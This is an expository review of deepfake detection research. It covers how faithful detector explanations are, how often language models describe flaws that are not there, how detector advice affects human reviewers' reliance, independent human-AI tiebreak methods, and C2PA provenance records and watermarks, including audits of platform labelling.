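Image generators can leave unusual patterns in an image's high-frequency detail, the fine variation between neighbouring pixels. Detectors can use these patterns, but people can hardly see them, so a readable explanation may leave out the cause of a detector's verdict.

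In *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021), Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars showed this preference for fine patterns in a controlled experiment. They marked one set of real face images with a small white square, covered the rest of each image with faint stripes, and trained a network to separate these images from unmarked ones. A person would notice the square first, but the network's heatmaps mostly highlighted the stripes. After the researchers filtered out fine detail, the heatmaps moved to the square and accuracy was still 99.8%.

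They then trained two detectors to distinguish photographs of faces from fakes made by StyleGAN, an early face generator. One learned from the original images and reached 99.97% accuracy. The other learned from images filtered to keep edges but remove much of the fine texture, and reached 98.57%. When they tested the first detector on filtered images, its accuracy fell to 50%, so it had depended almost entirely on the fine texture.

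In a survey, 84 people looked at fake faces with a heatmap from each of two detectors and chose the heatmap closer to their own idea of why the image was fake. Sixty-nine mostly chose the heatmaps from the detector trained without the fine texture, 13 mostly chose the other detector's, and two were evenly split. The preferred heatmaps tended to highlight visible oddities such as mismatched earrings and strange teeth.

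The preferred heatmaps also did better in a deletion test. Removing the 20% of pixels they ranked highest reduced the filtered detector's accuracy to near chance, while removing a random 20% left it about 75% accurate. The unfiltered detector, by contrast, was still about 99% accurate without the pixels its heatmap ranked highest, but fell to chance when random pixels were removed. Wang and colleagues explain that the texture pattern covered the whole image, so deleting one compact area left most of it intact, while scattered deletions disrupted it everywhere.

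The participants therefore preferred explanations of a different detector, one that relied on features they could see, rather than a different explanation of the same verdict. That detector was 1.4 percentage points less accurate, a loss that may be worthwhile for a newsroom. But keeping the more accurate detector and showing users the other one's heatmaps would be misleading.

Baldassarre and colleagues tried similar filtering on video and advise against it. One filter reduced the detector's AUC from 0.89 to 0.82, and detectors trained with the other failed to learn the task. The heatmaps did not improve consistently. However, they filtered only the training videos, and the mismatch with the unfiltered test videos may have contributed to the poor results.

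### How often written reasons describe flaws that are not there

To count invented flaws, researchers need a list of the real ones. *TriDF* (Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains about 5,000 pairs of real and fake items covering 16 kinds of deepfake. Human annotators recorded the visible or audible flaws in the fakes. The researchers then told language models that an item was fake and asked them to list every flaw. Another language model matched the answers to the annotators' categories.

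If annotators marked four flaws and a model named five, two of which matched, it found 50% of the marked flaws and 60% of its own list was unsupported. These are the average results for three leading models of the time:

| Model | Marked flaws found: images | Unsupported flaws: images | Marked flaws found: video | Unsupported flaws: video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 62.4% | 54.4% | 60.9% |
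| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1% | 54.3% | 30.2% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 65.1% | 33.2% | 65.9% |

More than half of the flaws that each model named were therefore unsupported, and about 98% or more of the answers about images contained at least one unsupported flaw. Claude found the most real flaws, but its answers were about twice as long as other models', which also gave it more chances to make errors. Two systems built to explain fake images, FakeShield and FakeVLM, did worse than all three: 83.2% and 77.9% of the flaws they named, respectively, were unsupported.

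These rates probably overstate how often the models invent flaws. A real flaw that the annotators missed counts as unsupported, and an answer gets the worst score if the matching software finds no flaw in it. Companies have also released newer models since the test. But telling the models that every item was fake removed one source of error, since they did not have to justify a wrong verdict.

Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), in *Beyond Generation*, found no invented flaws. They asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, to judge five real and five AI-generated faces in five separate runs. One researcher then compared the written reasons with the images. The audit's rules explain much of the contrast with *TriDF*. An answer counted as a hallucination only if its verdict was correct. Depending on the model, between 3 and 20 of the 48 usable answers had the wrong verdict, and the researcher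 put these in a separate category even if they cited a flaw in a genuine photograph. Having one auditor decide whether reasons seem reasonable is also more lenient than checking them against a list of flaws prepared in advance. Salamon and colleagues recommend using several auditors in future.

Automatic scores based on wording can miss invented evidence. "The shadow beside the car falls the wrong way" and "the shadow beside the lamp falls the wrong way" are almost identical, but one may be true and the other false. *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)* (Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models' explanations with reasons based on human annotations. A common measure of similarity in meaning scored 15 of the models between 0.53 and 0.62 out of 1. The researchers had also trained a language model to rate explanations against the image, and its average ratings varied much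 more, from 2.32 to 3.59 out of 5. EwF's results rest on similar text measures, so they warrant caution.

The trained judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only examples that two human experts had rated the same. The judge assesses whether an explanation fits the picture, so a high rating does not show that the explanation describes what caused the detector's verdict. In the election video example, the judge could give the sentence about the teeth a high rating even if the teeth played no part in the verdict.

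### XPlainVerse and its challenge

For *XPlainVerse*, Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) assembled a million real and manipulated images with 1.53 million written explanations. They asked 12 people to explain 2,000 of the fakes, and raters compared these explanations with machine-written ones. The raters preferred the machine's version 61.8% of the time and the human version 30.0%, with the rest tied. They also judged the machine's version better grounded in the image 60.3% of the time and the human version 32.5%.

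The language models that wrote the explanations had a large advantage over the human writers. Both saw the fake image and the original photograph, but only the models received the editing instruction and a list of differences between the two versions. The result shows that a language model can describe a known edit well. It provides little evidence about the quality of a detector's own reasons, because a detector examining a suspicious upload has no original to compare it with.

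Raters' preferences also depended on the audience. They chose a short explanation with one main reason over a detailed one for general users (46.5% to 38.3%), but favored the detailed version for technical users (73.9% to 7.5%).

Narang and colleagues used two scores to measure whether an explanation cites the right evidence, one for objects and one for claimed flaws. A language model extracts these items from the explanation and from a reference text. It then checks what share of the explanation's items the reference supports (P) and what share of the reference's items the explanation covers (R). Each score is 2PR / (P + R).

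The researchers trained a model called LLaVA on the dataset. On images from unfamiliar generators, its F1 score for detection fell from 96.2 to 25.1. Its evidence score fell from 0.36 to 0.20, but the overall similarity of its text to the references fell only from 0.70 to 0.65 for simple explanations and to 0.64 for detailed ones. Readers would have had little warning from the text that the model was now usually wrong about fakes.

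The dataset then became the basis of a competition. The organisers' report, *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026), gives results for five finalists on 200,000 hidden images. The finalists scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on detection, but only between 0.34 and 0.42 on evidence. Antvengers, the team with the best detector, ranked third on evidence with 0.394, one place behind Team1, which had the weakest detector but scored 0.402 on evidence. Detection counted for half of the final mark and evidence for 15%, so improving the detection score raised the final mark more than improving the evidence score by the same amount.

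When five people independently explained the same ten *XPlainVerse* images, their evidence score against one another was only 0.44. An image can contain several real flaws, and two careful writers may choose different ones. The finalists' evidence scores may therefore be low partly because they described real flaws that the reference text left out. This comparison between people and the finalists is rough, because it rests on ten images and the finalists had trained on explanations written in the same style as the references.

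Even a perfect evidence score would not establish faithfulness. In the winning entry, by the team Pixel Sleuth, one group of networks classified the image and a separate language model wrote the explanation. The language model could describe a real flaw in the image that had no effect on the classifier's verdict.

Deletion tests, evidence scores and preference votes grade the explanation but do not measure whether reading it improves a reviewer's decisions. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 73.2% of participants felt they had become better at recognising fakes, but the researchers did not test whether they had. Narang and colleagues leave the question of whether explanations help users verify a verdict to future work. Answering it requires people to judge the same media with and without explanations, including cases where the detector is wrong.

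## What scores and explanations do to human reviewers

Several research teams have tested whether a detector's advice improves people's decisions. Most of their participants were members of the public, not fact-checkers. In some experiments the detector was imaginary, which let the researchers choose when its advice would be wrong.

### Accepting and rejecting a verdict

Appropriate reliance means accepting a detector's verdict when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers call accepting a wrong verdict over-reliance and rejecting a right one under-reliance.

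| | Reviewer accepts the verdict | Reviewer rejects the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Verdict is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

In the election example, a reviewer over-relies on the detector if they accept the fake announcement as real because the detector did not flag it, and under-relies on it if they dismiss a correct warning because the official looks natural.

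A reviewer's accuracy can rise without any improvement in appropriate reliance. Suppose a detector is right about 80 of 100 clips, and a reviewer accepts 60% of its right verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones. The reviewer decides correctly on 60 clips, by accepting 48 right verdicts and rejecting 12 wrong ones. If a merely persuasive explanation leads the reviewer to accept 70% of the right verdicts and 50% of the wrong ones, the total rises to 56 + 10 = 66, although the reviewer is no better at telling good advice from bad.

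In general, if a detector is right in a share *q* of cases, and a reviewer accepts a share *a* of its right verdicts and *w* of its wrong ones, the reviewer's accuracy is *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*). If the detector is right only half the time, the reviewer in the example gets 60 clips right with or without the persuasive explanation. If the detector is right less often than that, the explanation lowers the reviewer's accuracy. The accuracy reported in an experiment therefore depends heavily on how often its designers let the detector be right.

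### Advice without reasons

Much of the later work builds on *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022). Groh and colleagues showed authentic videos and deepfakes to 15,016 people in two online studies. In the part that tested advice, participants judged a video, saw the leading detector's estimate of how likely it was to be fake, and could then revise their answer. Participants were 66% accurate without the detector's help and 73% accurate with it, according to *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), which compares these results with its own survey.

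Participants could have gained more from the detector's estimates. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024) report in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* that participants adjusted their answers only 24% of the time and switched between real and fake only 12% of the time. When the detector was wrong, its estimate often made them less accurate. The same group therefore relied on the detector too little in some cases and too much in others.

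Groh and colleagues report that people helped by the detector did better than either people or the detector alone. There is some doubt about the comparison with the detector, because published figures for its accuracy differ. *Diverse Misinformation* gives the detector's accuracy as 65%, which is about what the best entry in Facebook's challenge scored on user videos. But Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed judgements of 54 videos from the experiment and found that the detector classified 78% of them correctly. If it was equally accurate on the videos most participants saw, they would have done better by accepting all its verdicts.

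Josephs and colleagues tested whether a more striking warning would persuade more people. One warning was a sentence stating that the model had classified the video as fake. The other was a "Caricature", a version of the video in which software exaggerates the flaws so that a fake face ripples and warps. Each of 298 participants judged 60 videos, half of them fake, before and after seeing one of the two kinds of warning. The Caricatures changed people's answers more often than the text did. They also led to higher accuracy on fakes of medium and high difficulty, though not on easy ones.

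The experiment used a simulated model that was always right, so a more persuasive warning could only help. A real detector would sometimes distort a genuine face, and a reviewer might find that false alarm very hard to reject. The results are good evidence that visual warnings persuade people, but they cannot show whether such warnings improve appropriate reliance.

Participants who were more confident at the start adjusted their answers less after seeing the advice (a correlation of −0.39), but their initial accuracy had almost no relationship with their willingness to adjust (0.01). In *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, 292 British participants judged disinformation images and then saw a detection tool's correct verdict. How far they relied on it also depended on their confidence, as well as on how realistic the image looked.

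Showing the advice later might protect independent thinking. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* compared advice given while people were deciding with advice given after an initial evaluation. Advice improved deepfake detection in both cases, and the timing made no difference to performance.

### Telling people the false positive rate

Developers can also tell reviewers how often a tool makes mistakes. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, recruited 400 people in the United States and analysed 390 valid responses. Each participant judged 32 images of faces with one imaginary detector and 32 with another. The researchers said one had a 3% false positive rate and the other 30%, but both gave the right verdict on exactly half of the images.

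Some participants had first read two accounts of harm caused by synthetic images. The table shows how often people agreed with each kind of verdict.

| Verdict | Read about harms first | Told 3% | Told 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Synthetic" | No | 59% | 53% |
| "Synthetic" | Yes | 57% | 63% |
| "Real" | No | 67% | 74% |
| "Real" | Yes | 70% | 72% |

Among people who had not read the accounts, the higher false positive rate made "synthetic" verdicts less persuasive, which is sensible, but it also made "real" verdicts more persuasive. Zhou and colleagues suggest that participants assumed a tool with many false alarms would rarely miss a fake.

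That assumption may be wrong, because nobody had told them how many fakes either tool missed. Suppose half of the images are synthetic and both tools catch 90% of them. About 91% of "real" verdicts are then correct at a 3% false positive rate, and about 88% at a 30% rate, so "real" verdicts from the tool with more false alarms are slightly less reliable. They would be more reliable only if that tool also missed fewer fakes, as it might if its owner had lowered the threshold for calling an image fake. Reviewers need both error rates to compare the tools' "real" verdicts.

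People who had read about harms showed the reverse pattern for "synthetic" verdicts. They agreed more often with the tool that supposedly raised more false alarms. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a preference for caution. However, the reading did not make participants more worried about synthetic images by the end of the experiment, so it is unclear why the two groups behaved differently.

Telling participants that a tool had a lower false positive rate barely affected their trust in it, which averaged 3.75 out of 7, compared with 3.62 for the other tool. Both scores were below the midpoint. Participants also agreed more readily with "real" verdicts than with "synthetic" ones throughout. On a platform, that tendency would make correct warnings less effective and make people more likely to believe fakes that the detector had labelled "real".

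### Written reasons and news articles

The largest comparison of lay people with professionals used news articles, not deepfakes. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024), 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists rated the truthfulness of eight articles. They rated each article before and after seeing a simulated AI system's rating. The system's ratings were correct for six articles and deliberately wrong for the other two, one true and one fake.

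Each participant used one of three versions of the system. One gave only its rating, another highlighted important claims and emotional language, and the third added a written reason. Across all three versions, average accuracy was as follows:

| | Alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |
| AI system | 75% | – |

The crowdworkers did better with the system than either did alone, so they must have rejected some of its wrong ratings. Schmitt and colleagues had made this easier by choosing clearly true and clearly false articles for the two errors. A detector's mistakes on deepfakes are much harder for most people to notice.

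Written reasons helped crowdworkers most, bringing them close to the journalists' accuracy. Journalists gained almost nothing from any version, perhaps because they were already right most of the time and more accurate than the system. But only eight to ten journalists used each version, too few to rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

Explanations also increased trust, and Schmitt and colleagues warn that the written reasons led some crowdworkers to trust the system blindly when it was wrong. Crowdworkers and journalists both agreed with the system less on the mislabelled articles than on the others, but crowdworkers still agreed with it more than journalists did. The experiment included only two mislabelled articles, so it is better evidence that over-reliance occurs than of how common it is.

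The reasons were unusually good. People had written them, partly from fact-checking sites, as an idealised version of what a future system might produce. They could include facts from outside the article, so crowdworkers received new evidence about the claim as well as an explanation of the rating. A heatmap of a face provides no such evidence. For the election video, an equivalent reason would be that the official was abroad on the day of the supposed announcement, or that the election authority's website lists every polling station as open.

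In *Enhancing Image Comprehension*, Ahmed, Busireddy and Dey (2025) compared contextual explanations of 15 altered or synthetic images with explanations that left out the context. The contextual ones did better on every measure. Language models wrote explanations about as good as those of human experts, but had trouble conveying people's motives in complex situations. Since every image was altered or synthetic, the study does not show whether context would help someone reject a false claim that a genuine photograph is fake. It might, because a reviewer can check a claim about where an official was, while few can check one about skin texture.

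### Heatmaps and wrong verdicts

Two recent experiments tested visual explanations on deepfake faces and reached different conclusions about over-reliance.

*Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026) tested visual explanations on a representative sample of 381 UK residents. The explanations made participants more accurate and increased their trust in the detector, but did not improve appropriate reliance. People who received more information from the explanations often accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice.

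These results are compatible, as the arithmetic above shows, because people can become more accurate by accepting more advice from a detector that is usually right. They may also learn something from looking more closely at the highlighted area, whatever they think of the verdict. A newsroom that measured only accuracy would consider the explanations a success and could miss that its staff had started to accept the detector's errors.

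*The Impact of Neural Network Visualizations on User Decision Making* (Brna, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment for a master's thesis at Brno University of Technology. Brna divided 204 participants into three groups, who judged faces with no help, with a detector's percentage score, or with the score and a Grad-CAM++ heatmap. Half of the 60 images were real and half were fake, and Brna chose them so that the detector was wrong about half of them.

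Overall accuracy was almost the same in all three groups, at 66.6% without help, 64.8% with the score and 65.9% with the score and heatmap. This is expected when the detector is wrong half the time. On images the detector had classified correctly, median accuracy was about 78% in both aided groups and about 72% in the unaided group. On images it had misclassified, people who saw only the score did significantly worse than people without help, but those who also saw the heatmap did not.

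Brna concludes that heatmaps softened the effect of wrong scores. The comparison is suggestive, but only one of the two aided groups differed significantly from the unaided group, and that does not establish that the aided groups differed from each other. Overall, the aided groups agreed with the detector at nearly the same rate, 62.5% with the score alone and 61.1% with the heatmap, and the difference was not significant.

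Better evidence comes from a measure that rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones. The heatmap group did significantly better on this measure than the score-only group when the detector was wrong. This analysis covered 167 of the 204 participants.

Participants found the heatmaps of little use, but those who saw them reported relying on the system more than those who saw only a score. People's opinions of an explanation can therefore be a poor guide to how it affects their decisions.

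The thesis deserves less weight than a replicated study because it reports one experiment by a student who tested many comparisons and recruited at least some of the participants from among friends. Still, its central result is plausible. When a heatmap highlights a patch of background, a reviewer may notice that something is wrong with the verdict, which a score of 76% alone cannot show. Whether this happens probably depends on the heatmap method and the kind of error, so the British and Czech results could both be right for the explanations tested.

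Many developers evaluate explanations without including genuine images. *LayLens* (2025), which presents a tool that simplifies technical explanations, tested it with 15 people and ten manipulated images. Participants preferred the simplified version in 65.3% of cases, and 80% felt more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. Because the test included no genuine images, it could not show whether this confidence would lead people to reject real ones.

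In *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026), three computer vision experts rated a detector's written explanations as roughly comparable to human ones. The researchers included only images that the detector had classified correctly, to measure explanation quality separately from accuracy. That is reasonable for judging the writing, but a fluent explanation is dangerous when the detector is wrong, and the study excluded those cases.

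### Letting people and detectors judge separately

Berger and colleagues propose a method, the hybrid confirmation tree, that doesn't ask reviewers to evaluate advice. A person and an AI system judge an item without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

Let *p*_H be the accuracy of each person and *p*_AI the accuracy of the detector, and assume that all three make their errors independently. The final answer is right in three situations:

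- The person and the detector are both right, with probability *p*_H · *p*_AI.
- The person is right, the detector is wrong and the tiebreaker is right, with probability *p*_H²(1 − *p*_AI).
- The person is wrong, the detector is right and the tiebreaker is right, with probability (1 − *p*_H) · *p*_AI · *p*_H.

The method's accuracy is the sum of the three. If people are right 70% of the time and the detector is right 78% of the time, 1,000 clips divide as follows.

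| First person | Detector | Clips | Tiebreaks | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 546 | 0 | 546 |
| Right | Wrong | 154 | 154 | 108 |
| Wrong | Right | 234 | 234 | 164 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 388 | 818 |

Accuracy is about 82%, higher than for the people or the detector alone. That matches a majority vote of the three, but the second person has to look at only 39% of the clips.

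This advantage disappears if people are too inaccurate. By the formula, the method beats the detector alone only when (*p*_H / (1 − *p*_H))² is greater than *p*_AI / (1 − *p*_AI). For a detector with 78% accuracy, people have to be right more than about 65% of the time. In *DF26*, volunteers who watched clips from recent video generators were right about 64% of the time on an even mix of real and fake clips. Pairs of such people would reach about 77% with this detector, slightly less than the detector alone.

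Berger and colleagues tested the method on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying reviews, and judging the deepfake videos from Groh and colleagues' experiment. They calculated what the method would have decided by combining the AI's answer with the unaided answers of each possible pair of people, so no one was recruited as a tiebreaker.

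The method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and was 4.45 points across the pooled datasets. It needed a tiebreak in 22% to 49% of cases.

The gain came from cases where the person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, independent tiebreakers sided with it 71% of the time, while people who saw its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time. Tiebreakers did worse when the AI was wrong, rejecting its answer only 47% of the time, while people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time.

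Tiebreakers are therefore a weaker check on wrong verdicts. If their errors were fully independent of the AI's, they would be equally likely to be right whether or not the AI was. The 47% suggests that items that mislead an AI system also tend to be hard for people. With the measured rates, the method gets about 785 clips right in the 1,000-clip example, rather than 818. A person who sees the detector's advice gets about 749 right, so the method still helps, but its benefit falls from about seven percentage points to less than four.

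The method also depends on a good detector. Across the ten datasets, it was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. If those differences stayed the same, the method would become worse than advice once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%. Many detectors come close to that on unfamiliar media, so a newsroom would first have to test its detector on the kinds of clips it receives.

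The comparison with explained advice is less relevant to deepfakes because the deepfake dataset had no explanation condition, so nobody has compared the independent method with a detector that explains its verdicts on deepfakes. Four other datasets included explanations, in 16 experimental conditions with 50,390 decisions. The independent method did better than explained advice in 11 conditions, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a task in which people tried to recognise deceptive hotel reviews and were right only 51% of the time without help. Explanations did not consistently make people better at distinguishing right advice from wrong.

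A newsroom could use its most experienced staff as tiebreakers. In the five datasets where Berger and colleagues could compare individuals, including the deepfake one, people in the bottom third gained 17 points when someone from the top third broke their ties. With a tiebreaker from the bottom third, people were slightly less accurate than they would have been with advice. A junior reporter could make the initial judgement and call on an editor or an outside forensic expert only if the reporter and the detector disagree. The reporter would have to judge the file before seeing the detector's score, which is difficult with most current tools because they display the score as soon as someone uploads a file.

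The extra work matters more to a platform. If 39% of 10,000 clips needed a tiebreak, reviewers would make 13,900 judgements instead of 10,000. That may be worthwhile for clips about an election but too much work for everything users report.

Researchers can also average many independent judgements. In *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, about six people and 95 detectors rated each video. On a standard set of deepfakes, the combined human ratings were 89.0% accurate, the combined detectors 86.9%, and both together 94.1%. On phone footage, most of the benefit came from asking several people. The combined detectors were only 60.7% accurate on this footage, and adding them to the human ratings changed accuracy from 92.8% to 92.4%.

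The same study found no video on which the human and AI groups were both confidently wrong, and treats this as evidence that their errors are independent. The evidence is weak because such errors were rare. On phone footage, for example, the human group was confidently wrong on about ten of 1,000 videos and the detectors on about nine. If the errors were independent, the expected overlap would be less than 0.1 videos.

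### What fact-checkers ask for

TRIED draws partly on interviews with fact-checkers. In it, anlen and Wojciak ask developers mainly for information about whether a tool suits a given clip. If a detector was developed without any Khmer data, for example, a fact-checker with a Khmer recording needs to know that before a heatmap of the recording can be useful.

The experiments on deepfakes have mostly tested explanations of a single verdict on a single image. Zhou and colleagues' study comes closest to what fact-checkers requested, because it gave people information about the tool as a whole. Its results suggest that developers should publish the false positive rate together with the share of fakes missed, for material similar to the user's. Zhou and colleagues also recommend outside audits and openness about training data, since performance figures alone may not persuade people who distrust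 the system.

It is unclear how far results from lay participants apply to fact-checkers. Professionals may resist wrong advice better, as the 27 journalists did, but they may also gain less from advice in general. In Berger and colleagues' data on expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve on plain AI advice, while independent judgements with a tiebreak raised accuracy by three points. However, dermatologists work on images with an established diagnosis and have trained for years on that task. Few journalists have comparable training in recognising generated video.

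Experimental conditions also differ from those of real review work. Nearly all the experiments told participants to look for fakes and made about half of the items fake. When Josephs and colleagues reduced the share of fakes to 20%, unaided participants caught 54.8% of them, down from 73.3%. Platform moderators see a much smaller share of fakes than that and may be even more likely to let one through. Fact-checkers work mostly on clips that somebody already suspects, so the usual even split is closer to their job.

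Researchers still need to study these questions with professionals using working detectors. In November 2026, Hashmi and colleagues proposed future research on the effects of detector scores, uncertainty displays and explanations, and on whether people rely on them appropriately.

Such tests would also have to account for the other evidence fact-checkers can use. Participants usually had only the file, the detector's output and a choice between real and fake. Fact-checkers can also search for the original footage, call the election office or decide not to publish. In the deepfake data, some participants left the slider at its midpoint because they could not tell, and Berger and colleagues randomly assigned those answers to real or fake. A newsroom may be right to conclude that it cannot tell, and that can be enough to stop a story.

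## Marking media at the source: provenance records and watermarks

A fact-checker looking for signs of AI in a file depends on traces left by accident. The makers of cameras and generators can instead add a signal deliberately, which gives software something definite to look for. Gazis and colleagues describe this approach as asking "where did this come from?" instead of "does it look fake?"

Developers mark media mainly with provenance records and watermarks. A provenance record is signed information attached to a file that states where the file came from and how it was edited. A watermark is a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself that software can recognise as the mark of a generator.

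### The argument for marking

In 2021, Leibowicz and colleagues argued that identifying a signature a tool added on purpose is far easier than working out whether AI made an unmarked file. Most people who make synthetic media rely on consumer apps, so the companies behind those apps have the most influence. App stores could also refuse to carry generators that add no signature.

The paper says that marking would not stop Nation-state Nancy, who can build her own generator, but "will defeat" Propagandist Paul and Bully Bob, a teenager who makes fakes of his schoolmates. This is too confident about Paul, because he often reshares synthetic media that other people made, and it may have lost its mark before he finds it. Raza points out that marking also does nothing about live scam calls.

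Signed records also largely avoid the detection dilemma. Anyone can check a digital signature, but creating one requires a secret key, so a forger who studies the checking software learns nothing that would help to fake a signature. The forger can still remove the record, so the system is much better at confirming a file's stated origin than at exposing a fake that has no record.

### A provenance record from camera to screen

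The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that builds on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. Companies usually call these records Content Credentials. Suppose a local newspaper films the election official from the earlier example truthfully saying that every polling station is open.

1. **Capture or generation.** The camera writes a set of assertions, such as the time, the device and the fact that it recorded the scene. A generator would instead assert that AI made the clip. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the first consumer camera to do this was Leica's M11-P, in October 2023.
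2. **Signing.** The camera's software calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the recording changes. It puts the hash and the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate shows whose key it is.
3. **Editing.** The newspaper trims the video, so the old hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard writes a new record with a new hash, lists the trim, refers back to the camera's record and signs the result. Other software may drop the record or leave one that fails the check.
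4. **Upload.** The platform compresses the video, which changes the file again. It has to read the record first and then either write a new one or lose it. As a backup, the standard allows what Erokhin and Komendantova call a soft binding, in which a watermark or a fingerprint of the content helps software find a record stored elsewhere.
5. **Display.** The platform decides what viewers see. CJID's *Can We Trust AI Labels?*, from a West African journalism organisation, describes LinkedIn's "CR" badge. Users who select it can see whether generative AI was involved, which camera or software made the file, when, and who issued the record.

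To check the record, software recalculates the hash, compares it with the signed one and confirms that it trusts the certificate. If both checks pass, the key's owner signed these statements about this file, and nobody has changed the file since.

A valid record doesn't show that the content is true. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) notes that C2PA's signed assertions support checks of provenance "without establishing factual accuracy". The official could be lying to a real camera. Somebody could also take genuine, signed footage of a closed polling station from an earlier election and post it with a false caption. The record might expose the false caption by showing the original date, but only to a viewer who opened it.

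A missing provenance record is little help in judging whether a recording is genuine. Most genuine recordings never had one, and many that did have lost it. Erokhin and Komendantova report that official guidance does not treat a missing record or watermark as proof of manipulation. Nor does a missing watermark prove authenticity, since a forger can use a generator that doesn't add one.

### How software recognises a watermark

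A watermark is embedded in the image itself, not in a separate record that can be lost. Software makes many small changes to the image, during or just after generation, in a pattern set by a secret key. People cannot see the pattern, but a detector with the key can measure how closely a file matches it.

Suppose the pattern carries a fixed sequence of 32 binary digits. The detector reads 32 digits from every image and counts how many match that sequence. About 16 match in an unmarked image, because each digit has a 50% chance of matching, while all 32 match in a fresh marked image. Sharing damages the pattern, and in this example each digit in a recompressed copy has a 90% chance of surviving.

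The developer has to choose a threshold *t*, the number of matching digits an image needs to pass as marked. The chance that an unmarked image passes is [C(32, *t*) + … + C(32, 32)] / 2³², where C(32, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* digits out of 32.

| Matches required | False alarms per million unmarked images | Marked, recompressed copies recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 26 of 32 | 268 | 96% |
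| 28 of 32 | 10 | 79% |
| 30 of 32 | 0.1 | 37% |

A longer sequence reduces both kinds of error. With 64 digits and a threshold of 50, the detector would recognise 99.9% of the damaged copies and raise about four false alarms per million. But each digit then gets a smaller part of the image, which makes it harder to hide and easier to damage.

The clearest advantage of watermarks is that they produce few false alarms. In the earlier platform example, with 1,000 synthetic videos among a million, only 2.9% of the detector's flags were correct. If all the synthetic videos carried the 32-digit watermark, a threshold of 28 would find about 790 of them with ten false alarms, so almost 99% of the flags would be correct. If only 200 carried it, 94% of the flags would still be correct, but the watermark detector would find only about 158 of the 1,000 synthetic videos.

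This calculation assumes that the digits in unmarked files behave like coin tosses, which a developer would have to confirm on real photographs and videos. A correctly detected mark can also mislead, because a tool that uses AI only to sharpen a genuine photograph may add the same mark as one that generates a scene. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when their work is wrongly labeled as AI-made.

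Unlike signed records, watermarks are subject to the detection dilemma. A forger can use a public checker to test whether an altered copy still carries the mark. Young and colleagues were cautious about such tools for this reason, though Google and OpenAI offer them.

### Where the chain breaks

Some files never receive a mark. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and judged that 38% marked their output adequately. This figure counts products rather than images, so it does not show how much synthetic media was unmarked. Open-weight generators are a more lasting gap because a user who runs one on a private machine can choose software that adds no mark, and the developer cannot intervene.

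Other files lose their marks through ordinary use. A screenshot is a new image without the old record. Messaging apps re-encode videos to save data, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that most upload routes also strip C2PA records. A voter who forwards the fake announcement to a family group may remove its record without knowing it was there. Watermarks survive such handling better because they are part of the picture, though repeated compression can weaken them.

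Marks also fail when companies do not read one another's marks. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* lists nine platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, that say they find AI-generated media through marks in the file. There are several kinds of mark, though. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta's image generator used an IPTC metadata field instead of a C2PA record. In March 2026, Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

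Platforms that read C2PA data may not show it to users. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told the online publication Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

The losses at each step compound. If 80% of fakes came from tools that mark their output, 70% of those still had the mark at upload, and the platform labelled 65% of the marked fakes it received, viewers would see a label on 36% of all fakes. These figures are hypothetical, but several audits have measured how often platforms label marked media.

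### What platforms did with marked files

The simplest way to audit a platform is to post AI-generated files to it and count how many get labeled. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) did this with one video, and only one of the eight apps told users that the video wasn't real.

Indicator ran a much larger test in October 2025. It published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best, with 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators.

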